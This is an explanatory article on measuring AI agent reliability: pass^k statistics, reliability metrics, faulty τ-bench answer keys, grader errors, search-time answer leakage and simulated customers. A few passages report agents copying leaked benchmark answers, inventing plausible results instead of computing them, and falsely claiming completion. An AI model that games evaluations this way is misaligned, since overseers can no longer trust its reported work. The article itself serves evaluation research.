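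The variance formula also leaves out a good reason to favor quality over quantity. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70%, and the evaluator can write either 50 flawless tasks or 200 hasty ones, a tenth of which are impossible to pass because the answer key is wrong. The 50 tasks give a standard error of 6.5 points. The 200 tasks give a standard error of 3.4 points, but the agent's expected score on them is 63%, and adding more tasks of the same quality would not reduce this seven-point error. The typical error from both sources combined is 7.8 points, so the smaller set is more accurate. If only one task in 20 had a mistake, the larger set would be more accurate.

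## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

More tasks and cleaner tasks give a better estimate of the success rate, but that rate doesn't measure whether the airline's agent would treat the same request the same way twice. Evaluators have to run each task more than once to find out.

### All of k runs, or at least one

Along with τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. They contrast it with pass@k, a measure from code generation of the chance that the agent succeeds in at least one of k runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function, test them and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit tasks such as cancelling a passenger's ticket, where an airline can't try several attempts and keep the best.

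For a task on which the agent has success probability p, and for independent runs,

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging over tasks gives the score for the whole test. With k = 1, both measures equal the success rate.

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Success rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
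|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

In 2024, GPT-4o had a success rate of 61.2% and a pass^8 of just under 25% on the retail tasks of τ-bench. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had solved some tasks every time and the rest never, its pass^8 would have been 61.2%. The actual figure lies between these, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only now and then.

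Newer agents differ widely in how consistently they succeed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks similar to those in τ-bench, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Kimi-K3 had a success rate of 57.4% but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. The two models were therefore about 9 percentage points apart in success rate and about 30 points apart in pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% in every run.

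Pass^k measures whether an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same request, but it is easy to misread as a statement about k different customers. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulations, interprets pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That is correct only if all eight bring the same request. If they bring randomly chosen requests, the steady agent has a 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, chance of serving all of them, the same as the erratic agent. The advantage of the steady agent is that the airline can find out which requests it fails and send those to a human.

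### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates that Yao and colleagues give are

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, the failed run is in four of the ten possible pairs, so the estimated pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the failed run, so the estimated pass^3 is 0.4. The only group of five includes it, so the estimated pass^5 is 0. The estimated pass@2 is 1 because every pair contains at least one success.

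An agent with an estimate of 0 may still be able to succeed five times in a row. With an 80% chance of success per run, it would do so about a third of the time. The formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the test. Here the estimates of 0 are too low, and they are balanced by estimates of 1, which are too high, from tests in which all five runs succeed.

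A more obvious method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which for this task would give a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%, but this method is biased upward. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding each time it attempts a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and an evaluator runs the task twice. The four possible outcomes are equally likely: two successes, success then failure, failure then success, and two failures. Squaring the success rate gives 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, which average 37.5%. The group-counting formula gives 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average 25%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the biased method in effect counts some runs more than once, treating a reused result as a new one.

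Li and colleagues nevertheless chose the biased method for their 20-run study, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. The choice matters when k equals the number of runs. If a task has a 95% chance of success on each run, its true pass^20 is 36%, but the biased estimate from 20 runs averages 52%. The models' real drops from one run to 20 are therefore probably steeper than the published ones.

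Both unbiased formulas also assume that an earlier run doesn't affect a later one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the condition as leaving "external state unchanged for later trials". τ-bench meets it by starting every run from the same database. In a test on a live booking system, the first run may cancel the ticket that the second one needs.

### What a small pilot can't reveal about consistency

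The airline ran each of its 20 tasks only once. Even if the agent's true success rate were exactly 70%, its pass^8 could be anywhere from 5.8% to 70%. It would be 5.8% if the agent had a 70% chance of solving each task, and 70% if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest.

People often forecast pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k, which gives the lower limit. This forecast is correct only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the chances of success vary between tasks, the true pass^k is at least as high as the forecast. The difference can be very large. For the steady agent, the forecast is 1.7% and the true pass^k is 60%.

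Running each task a second time would help, but it would not be enough to determine pass^8. The following hypothetical agents have the same success rate and the same pass^2.

| Chances of success | Success rate | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 68% | 51% |
| 90% on four tasks in five, 40% on the fifth | 80% | 68% | 34% |

With two runs per task, both agents would succeed twice on 68% of tasks, once on 24% and never on 8%. An evaluator could not tell them apart this way even with a million tasks, though one is far more likely to succeed eight times in a row on the same task.

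*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves this in general for pass@k. If an evaluator runs each task n times and counts only successes, the results determine pass@k up to k = n, and usually not beyond, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The same proof covers pass^k with successes and failures swapped. There are exceptions at the extremes. For example, if each task were run twice and the two runs agreed on every task in an endless supply, each task's chance of success would have to be 0% or 100%, and pass^k would equal the success rate for every k.

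Singh and Singh also measured how much this matters on stored results for mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 runs each. They calculated how precisely 16 runs per problem could have estimated the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The highest failure rate compatible with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and over 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. Forecasting beyond the number of runs is still possible, but requires an assumption about how the chances vary between tasks.

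When k is close to n, the estimate for a single task is very unstable. In *AgentWorld*'s example, an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, and its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. A ninth success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and a tenth to 100%. If the agent's true chance of success on each run is 80%, its real pass^8 is 17%, and the estimate has a standard error of 30 percentage points, according to the exact formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive.

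Averaging over tasks reduces this error, but 50 tasks are too few to make it small. Suppose the airline ran 50 tasks eight times each, and the agent passed all eight runs on 15 of them. The estimated pass^8 would be 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 19% to 44%. After 400 runs, the airline still wouldn't know whether its agent dependably handles one request in five or more than two in five. Running the same tasks more times would help only if the agent's results on a task varied from run to run.

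### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether the agent succeeds, and only when the task stays exactly the same. To build a broader profile, Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They defined four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures that all run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | How they calculate it |
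|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between successes and failures over five runs |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity of the types of action in each run |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of their sequence |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool names |
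| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the tasks |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations when it does |

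The confidence figures are the agent's own ratings of its work, from 0 to 100, which it gives when asked after each task. GPT-4o judges whether the agent broke a rule and how serious the violation was. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this score because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

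The study first appeared in February 2026. *New Paper*, the researchers' newsletter post about that version, mentions 14 models and "only modest reliability gains" over nearly two years. The revised version, for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each model used one scaffold for GAIA and another for the 26 τ-bench airline tasks.

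The main finding was still that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps again because τ-bench leaves an agent fewer options.

Part of the contrast with accuracy comes from the scales. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which accompanies the study, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. An agent that fails nearly every task can still score high on consistency, and it can score well on robustness if faults don't reduce its few successes. Even the weakest agents therefore start high on the reliability scale and have less room to improve. The τ-bench trend also rests on only 26 tasks, and a different set of 26 could show a different trend.

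The separate measures are more useful to a buyer than the overall score. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Most models handled failed tool calls and changed data formats well.

Rewording the tasks reduced accuracy more. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences, and with instructions to keep all the information. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where prompt robustness scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent scored 0.88, so it lost about an eighth of its successes. Rabanser and colleagues think a reworded τ-bench request still leads to the same few tool calls, whereas a slightly different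 reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different search. Another possible cause is that GAIA requires exact matches, so a rewording that made the required answer format less clear could cause an agent to fail even if it found the right answer.

The predictability results give little reason to expect that an agent will ask for help when it needs it. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. On τ-bench, models have generally improved at distinguishing their successes from their failures, but for most of them stated confidence still separated the two hardly better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, an airline that let its agent handle only the requests for which the agent reported high confidence would see nearly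 the same failure rate as if the agent handled every request.

The newest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and most violations were mild. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation and plan to check against human judgement.

### Why five runs make an agent look steadier than it is

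The outcome-consistency score for one task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, and an even split would score 0. The score for the test is the average over tasks.

With five runs an even split can't happen, so an agent with a 50% chance on every task never scores 0. It gets five identical outcomes on 1/16 of tasks, for a score of 1. It gets a split of four to one on 5/16, for a score of 0.36, and a split of three to two on the remaining 10/16, for a score of 0.04. The average is 0.2, although no agent could be less consistent. In general, with K runs per task,

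expected score = true score + (1 − true score) / K

so every imperfect agent looks better than it is, and the inflation is greatest for the most erratic ones. Undoing it for five runs means subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8. The scores on the GAIA page, which run from 0.58 to 0.84, then become about 0.48 to 0.80. The order of the agents stays the same, but a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from 20.

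Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains where the formula came from. The February version gave every task a score of zero unless all five outcomes were identical, because of how it divided one estimate of the variance by another. After four readers noticed the mistake, the researchers chose the present formula because they wanted to describe the observed runs rather than predict others. That is a legitimate aim, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent cares about future runs. For that purpose, 1 − 5p̂(1 − p̂) would be a better score with five runs, since it averages 0 for the agent with a 50% chance of success on every task.

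Outcome consistency also needs to be reported with accuracy, as the ICC does. The least accurate agent on the GAIA page succeeds on 12.9% of questions but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it gives no credit for failing every time.

### Would a better agent simply be more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues list several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and different scaffolds could produce different profiles. The choice of measures and their weights is partly subjective. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, so agents run at settings chosen for higher accuracy may be less reliable than these results suggest.

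They also reject the objection that reliability will follow from capability and so needs no separate measurement. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, so that developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

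The arithmetic of pass^k supports both sides to some degree. At a success rate of 60%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 1.7% to 60%, so the success rate is a poor measure of consistency. At 99%, pass^8 must be between 92% and 99%. Greater capability therefore removes most of the possible variation in consistency, but only at success rates well above those in the study.

The GAIA results show a similar pattern. Two agents with accuracies of 30.8% and 33.2% have outcome-consistency scores of 0.73 and 0.58. After correction for the five runs, two runs of the same question would disagree about 17% of the time for the first agent and 26% for the second. The four most accurate agents, with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%, all score 0.83 or 0.84. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency, since the next most accurate agent, at 62.8%, scores only 0.60.

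The dashboard doesn't yet include newer models, which could show whether the differences keep shrinking. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 agents as the paper, with a note that the researchers had not had a chance to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. The finding of small reliability gains therefore applies to models released up to May 2026. Li and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 come from different tasks, so they can't extend the trend, but they show that consistency still varied greatly among the models available in August.

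## Wrong answer keys, grading errors and leaked answers

Every measure so far, from the success rate to pass^k, depends on each run being graded correctly. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task properly can fail every run, and adding more runs makes the failure look more certain.

Suppose two of the 20 answer keys in the airline's pilot are wrong. The agent scored 14 (70%), but its correct score would be 16 (80%) if it was wrongly marked as failing both tasks, or 12 (60%) if it was wrongly marked as passing both. That ten-point error is about as large as the standard error for 20 tasks. The confidence interval doesn't account for it, because the formula uses only the number of recorded successes.

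Two wrong answer keys in 20 would not be unusual. Reviewers who have checked published benchmarks task by task have found error rates of about 10% or more.

### A review of every τ-bench task

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed all 165 τ-bench tasks by hand for *SABER*, a paper mainly about preventing agents' mistakes. They estimated that faults in the tasks limited any agent's score to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks. In some, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one.

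Their corrections to the airline answer keys cover 24 of the 50 tasks. The faults include:

- **Keys that break the airline's own rules.** One key expects a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do.
- **Wrong details.** One key charges for two bags that should be free, and another puts the wrong passengers on a booking.
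- **Missing alternatives.** A customer booking a new flight could have three free bags or none, but the key accepts only none.
- **Missing actions.** A customer wants to move several flights to other dates and names a card for the fare difference, but the key expects no change to the database.

In the certificate task, a single fault causes agents that follow the policy to fail and agents that break it to pass.

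Not all of the 24 keys that were corrected would have caused a wrong grade. Some corrections only delete a needless search or calculation, or allow the same changes in another order. τ-bench compares final databases, so these corrections would rarely change the grade. This may be why a benchmark with faults in 48% of its tasks could still have a ceiling of 70%.

At least one correction is also open to dispute. In the task, a customer says that phone support has already approved a cancellation. The correction changed the expected outcome from no cancellation to the agent looking up the reservation and cancelling it. The reservation may not show whether anyone approved the cancellation, so an airline worried about fraud could reasonably prefer the original key. One of the banking tasks in τ³-bench tests this weakness with a customer who lies about an approval.

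### Scores on repaired and cleaned tasks

Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks and released them as τ-bench Verified. They then ran three models on both versions, three times each.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

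GPT-5 had the lowest airline score before the repairs and the highest after them. The original scores were too close to rank the models reliably, but GPT-5's 34-point rise is far larger than chance would explain. A company that compared these models on the original tasks might have rejected the best one.

Corrected answer keys account for only part of the rise in scores. The repaired version also has fuller customer instructions, which make some requests easier to understand. If a company's real customers are vague, its agent won't benefit from that part of the rise.

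Rabanser and colleagues took the simpler approach of dropping the 24 tasks, so their reliability study used only 26. Princeton's page for this smaller set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives further reasons for excluding tasks, such as dates in the past that made the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL also publishes results for all 50 tasks. Each page lists 13 agents, and the following averages come from those lists.

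| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The highest accuracy on each list rose from 59% to 83%, and the best calibration score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Calibration improved because wrong keys make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and completes 90% correctly. If a quarter of the keys are impossible to satisfy, it passes only 67.5%, and its confidence looks 22.5 points too high. A buyer could wrongly conclude that the agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it is likely to fail.

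Average consistency didn't change. An agent that fails a task on every run because the answer key is wrong gets a perfect consistency score for that task, so removing faulty tasks can raise or lower the average.

If both pages list the same 13 agents, these agents passed about 25% of runs on the 24 excluded tasks, compared with 62% on the rest. The excluded tasks may also have been harder. The compliance score rose too, although it should depend little on the answer key because GPT-4o judges compliance from the whole trajectory. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from an easier set of tasks. Cutting the set from 50 tasks to 26 also increases the standard error by about 39%.

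### Corrections in τ³-bench

τ²-bench kept the old airline and retail tasks along with their faults, and Sierra corrected them only in τ³-bench, 21 months after the original release. The documentation of a separate evaluation tool, EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, counts more than 75 fixes across airline, retail and banking tasks. Sierra doesn't give a total, but reports that it tightened the grading criteria as well as correcting the tasks. Stricter grading can lower a score, so an agent's results on the new version needn't be higher.

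Other benchmarks have needed similar repairs. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes changes to 28 of its coding tasks, 11 of which drew on an outside review by the AI company Z.AI. The changes made several previously unsolved tasks solvable, and no task remained unsolved. When every agent fails a task, an evaluator should check the task for errors before calling it difficult.

### Experts re-grade 496 runs

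Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the graders of four tool-use benchmarks. For each of 496 tasks, three experts judged the complete record of one agent run, including the tool calls and the changes to the data. They resolved disagreements by discussion and rejected the official grade in 92 cases (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main form of grading | Tasks | Grades rejected | Share |
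|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Code | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. All five expected tool actions and the final database matched, but the run failed because the agent's messages had to contain "1628", a total that includes flights the customer had asked to cancel.

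The audit lists this case under retail, but it is plainly an airline task. One of the cancelled reservations appears in Cuadron and colleagues' list of airline corrections. The mislabeling doesn't affect the arithmetic of the example, but it raises some doubt about whether all 112 tasks were retail.

Of the 11 wrong grades on τ²-bench, eight were successful runs marked as failures and three were failed runs marked as successes. These errors partly cancel out, so the official score was five successes, or 4.5 percentage points, too low. Reviewing only the runs marked as failures would have corrected the first eight errors but missed the other three, leaving the score three successes too high.

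LiveMCPBench uses a language model as its grader, which writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Over 23 complete runs of the same set-up, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Variation in the agent's own work contributed to this range, and Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't separate it from variation in the grading. More runs would average out random differences between gradings, but they wouldn't correct a grader that regularly accepts an agent's false claim to have finished.

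The audit has some weaknesses. It used one agent per benchmark, and the share of wrong grades can depend on the agent. The paper also introduces the team's own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, whose grades matched expert judgement in 95.5% of 420 cases. The team accepts that this isn't a controlled comparison, because those cases involved different tasks and models. The individual errors are easier to trust because readers can check them, for example by adding $402 and $306.

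The review took 89 hours of expert time, or about 11 minutes per task. At that rate, the airline could check one run of each of its 20 tasks in less than four hours.

Errors can also come from conflicting instructions in the benchmark and the scaffold, even when each instruction is reasonable by itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from AssistantBench, a web-browsing test. The benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore put an explanation in the answer field, which the benchmark graded as wrong.

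### What an agent scores by doing nothing

In another τ²-bench run from the audit, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns, and passed. The database hadn't changed, and the grading criteria didn't require the returns.

The original airline tasks had the same weakness. In at least three of the 24 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the answer key included no database change although the customer's request required one, so an agent that made the correct change would fail the database check and an agent that did nothing would pass. If a task also required no particular fact in the agent's messages, τ-bench counted an empty response as a success.

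Correcting the keys doesn't remove this weakness, because leaving the database unchanged is sometimes correct. In the corrected certificate task, the agent should check the customer's details and give no compensation. An agent that never replied would also leave the database in the correct state.

An evaluator can measure the problem by running an agent that does nothing and counting its successes. If six of the airline's 20 tasks don't require the agent to change anything or state any fact, the idle agent scores 30%. The agent in the pilot succeeded on 14 of the 20 tasks, or 70%. If those successes included all six of these tasks, it succeeded on only eight of the other 14, or 57%. The airline could make the six tasks more informative by requiring the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it is refusing.

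### Why faults matter more as agents improve

The effect of grading errors depends on how often the agent is right. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that the grader fails a correct run, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Then

expected score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The table shows the result when both kinds of error occur 10% of the time.

| True success rate | Expected score | Recorded failures that were really successes |
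|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |

Grading errors raise a weak agent's score, because the grader can mistakenly pass some of its many bad runs, and lower a strong agent's score, because the grader can mistakenly fail some of its many good ones. In this example, the errors cancel out when the agent's true success rate is 50%, so the score looks accurate even though one grade in ten is wrong.

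The last column matters most to developers. When an agent succeeds on half its runs, nine out of ten recorded failures are real, and studying them shows what to fix. When it succeeds on 95% of its runs, about two in three recorded failures are grading errors. A developer who changes the agent to pass those tasks may be training it to break the rules, as the certificate task would.

Grading errors also make agents harder to tell apart. The difference between two agents' expected scores is their true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.8 here. A true gap of ten points shrinks to eight, and an evaluator needs over 50% more tasks to detect it.

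This helps explain why faults in τ-bench went unnoticed. In 2024, GPT-4o failed about two thirds of its runs on the airline tasks, so an impossible task looked like another hard one. By 2025, the ceiling of roughly 70% was close enough to the best agents' scores to hide real progress.

### A solution the key didn't include

A stronger agent may also find a valid solution that the task's author never considered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, and the answer key lists a refusal as the correct response. But the policy does let basic economy passengers move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, which the benchmark recorded as a failure.

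Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, and its engineers consider it better for the customer than a refusal. But the model's system card, in the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it a loophole. The card also calls a second route a loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one instead of modifying it, and describes both as staying within the letter of the policy.

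τ-bench itself doesn't treat these routes consistently. In the example from the original paper, the agent should propose cancelling and rebooking when it can't change a basic economy ticket. One of the airline keys that Cuadron and colleagues corrected also requires an upgrade before a flight change. The same manoeuvre is therefore the expected answer in one task and a failure in another.

A better answer key can't settle whether the airline wants to allow the upgrade route. The airline may object if it sells basic economy tickets cheaply because passengers can't change them, but it should welcome the route if it is happy to collect the higher fare. It has to decide and write the rule clearly before anyone can grade such a run. Until then, a failed run like this one is a reason to reread the policy and doesn't show that the agent ignored it.

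### Answers on the open web

Leaked answers raise scores. The answers to GAIA's validation set are public, and agents search the web during the test, so an agent may come across the answer key while looking for evidence. Most of the outside researchers' GAIA results described earlier use this set.

Agents have already found leaked answers on a similar test, AssistantBench. Kapoor and colleagues studied 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the records from several of the benchmarks for suspicious behaviour. In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench had located the correct answer in published copies of the dataset or in research papers. The study also found agents guessing from common patterns and, on two scientific coding tests, writing in plausible results instead of calculating them. A grader that checks only the final output gives such runs full marks.

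In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured leakage on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of exposure. In the mildest, the search results include links to sites that host test questions. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

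Leakage was most common on older tests. An agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, compared with 3% on MedQA and 1% on the newer MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues report that its accuracy was above 95% when it had found a leaked answer, regardless of the question's difficulty, but accuracy is only 73% in their table for the 22 MedXpertQA questions in one of the leaked groups.

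The study's main finding, that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those for which no suspicious link appeared. But it found the answer to only three of the 149, so copying could have raised its score by about two points at most, unless the detection software missed some cases. The questions without suspicious links may simply have been harder.

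Neither study measured leakage on GAIA, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the possible effect. Suppose an agent would solve a share p of the questions by itself and finds the answers to a share L. If the leaked questions are as hard for it as the others, copying adds about

L × (1 − p)

to its score. For an agent with a true success rate of 60%, a leak of 3% of the answers then adds 1.2 points, and a leak of 24% adds 9.6. If the agent would have failed all the leaked questions, copying adds the full 3 or 24 points. The smaller leak would hardly matter in a pilot, but the larger one could make a mediocre agent look like a good one.

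An evaluator can look for leakage by searching trajectories for visits to pages that contain the questions. Blocking the best-known sites helps, but copies also appear on forums and in papers. GAIA's test set is safer because its answers are not public. Its questions are public, however, and someone may have published solutions to some of them.

### The few-shot agent that had seen the test

Answers can reach τ-bench agents through the scaffold, even though the agents can't browse the web. The official τ-bench code included a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contained examples of completed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself.

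The Princeton HAL team found the leak only when they analysed the records, after paying for a full set of runs with the agent. The leak was in the scaffold and would have affected every model they tested with it, so the ranking of the models could still have looked normal. The team removed the agent's results from their airline leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

The same mistake is easy to make in a small pilot. An airline's staff may improve the prompt by pasting in a conversation that went well, and later use the same request as a test task. If two of the 20 tasks get into the prompt this way and the agent passes them only for that reason, its score is again ten points too high. Repeating those tasks will make the agent look reliable, because the answer is in the prompt every time.

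## Simulated customers compared with real people

A τ-bench score depends on the language model that plays the customer, even when the answer keys are correct and no tasks have leaked. An agent can fail a run because the simulated customer made a mistake, or pass one it should have failed because the customer was unusually helpful.

### What the simulated customer controls

The hidden instructions specify what the customer wants, but the simulator determines how she pursues it. This includes whether she reveals everything at once or only what the agent asks for, whether she objects if the agent opens the wrong reservation, whether she argues with a refusal, and when she ends the conversation.

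A simulated customer can make a competent agent fail by ending the conversation too early. In a retail run that Barres and colleagues describe, the agent asked the customer to confirm the changes to her order, as the shop's policy requires. The simulator confirmed, told the agent to proceed, and put the stop signal in the same message. The run ended before the agent could call the tool, so the order never changed and the agent failed. An agent that broke the policy by making the same changes without asking could have passed.

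An over-helpful customer has the opposite effect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a person and GPT-4o playing Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The person needed eight turns. He typed little more than a name and zip code, had to identify himself twice, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order he meant. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, named the item, the order and the refund account in its confirmation, and needed only three turns.

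Suppose a weaker agent doesn't ask where the refund should go. The GPT-4o customer tells it anyway, but with the terse customer the agent has to guess, and it fails the run if it picks the wrong account.

### How often the simulator makes mistakes

Barres and colleagues measured simulator errors in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators checked every customer message against the simulator's instructions.

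| Domain | Conversations | Errors that blocked the task | Harmless errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

In most of the harmless errors, the customer broke the turn-taking rules or invented details that the agent could easily correct. Most of the blocking errors in airline and retail came from customers who left too early or forgot part of their instructions. One airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if her outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent told her the flight was unavailable, she asked it to look for other flights instead.

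The simulated telecom customer has fewer opportunities to make such mistakes. Its phone tools return short, readable results, and its instructions allow it to use one only when the agent asks, one action at a time. In all eight remaining errors, the customer signalled that it was being transferred to a human before the agent had made the transfer.

Total errors clearly fell, but three blocking errors in 50 conversations, compared with six, is too small a difference to show that blocking errors became rarer. The telecom tasks also differ from the others in many ways besides the tools, and Barres and colleagues had not yet tried giving tools to airline or retail customers.

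These rates are for GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer in 2025 and don't apply to other simulators. With Qwen3 235B as the customer, the best telecom agents each failed three of 342 runs, so that simulator can have caused at most three failures per agent.

### People in the customer's place

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still be nothing like a real customer, so counting its departures from them doesn't show how realistic it is. To compare simulators with people, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant read a task's instructions and played the customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 original τ-bench tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the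 same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as the simulator than with people. The largest gap, 14 percentage points, is about five standard errors. Luck will make the highest of 31 results a little too high, but it can't explain most of a gap that size.

About 29% of real people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents.

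The true gap may be even larger. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it probably also removed some who were trying but got confused.

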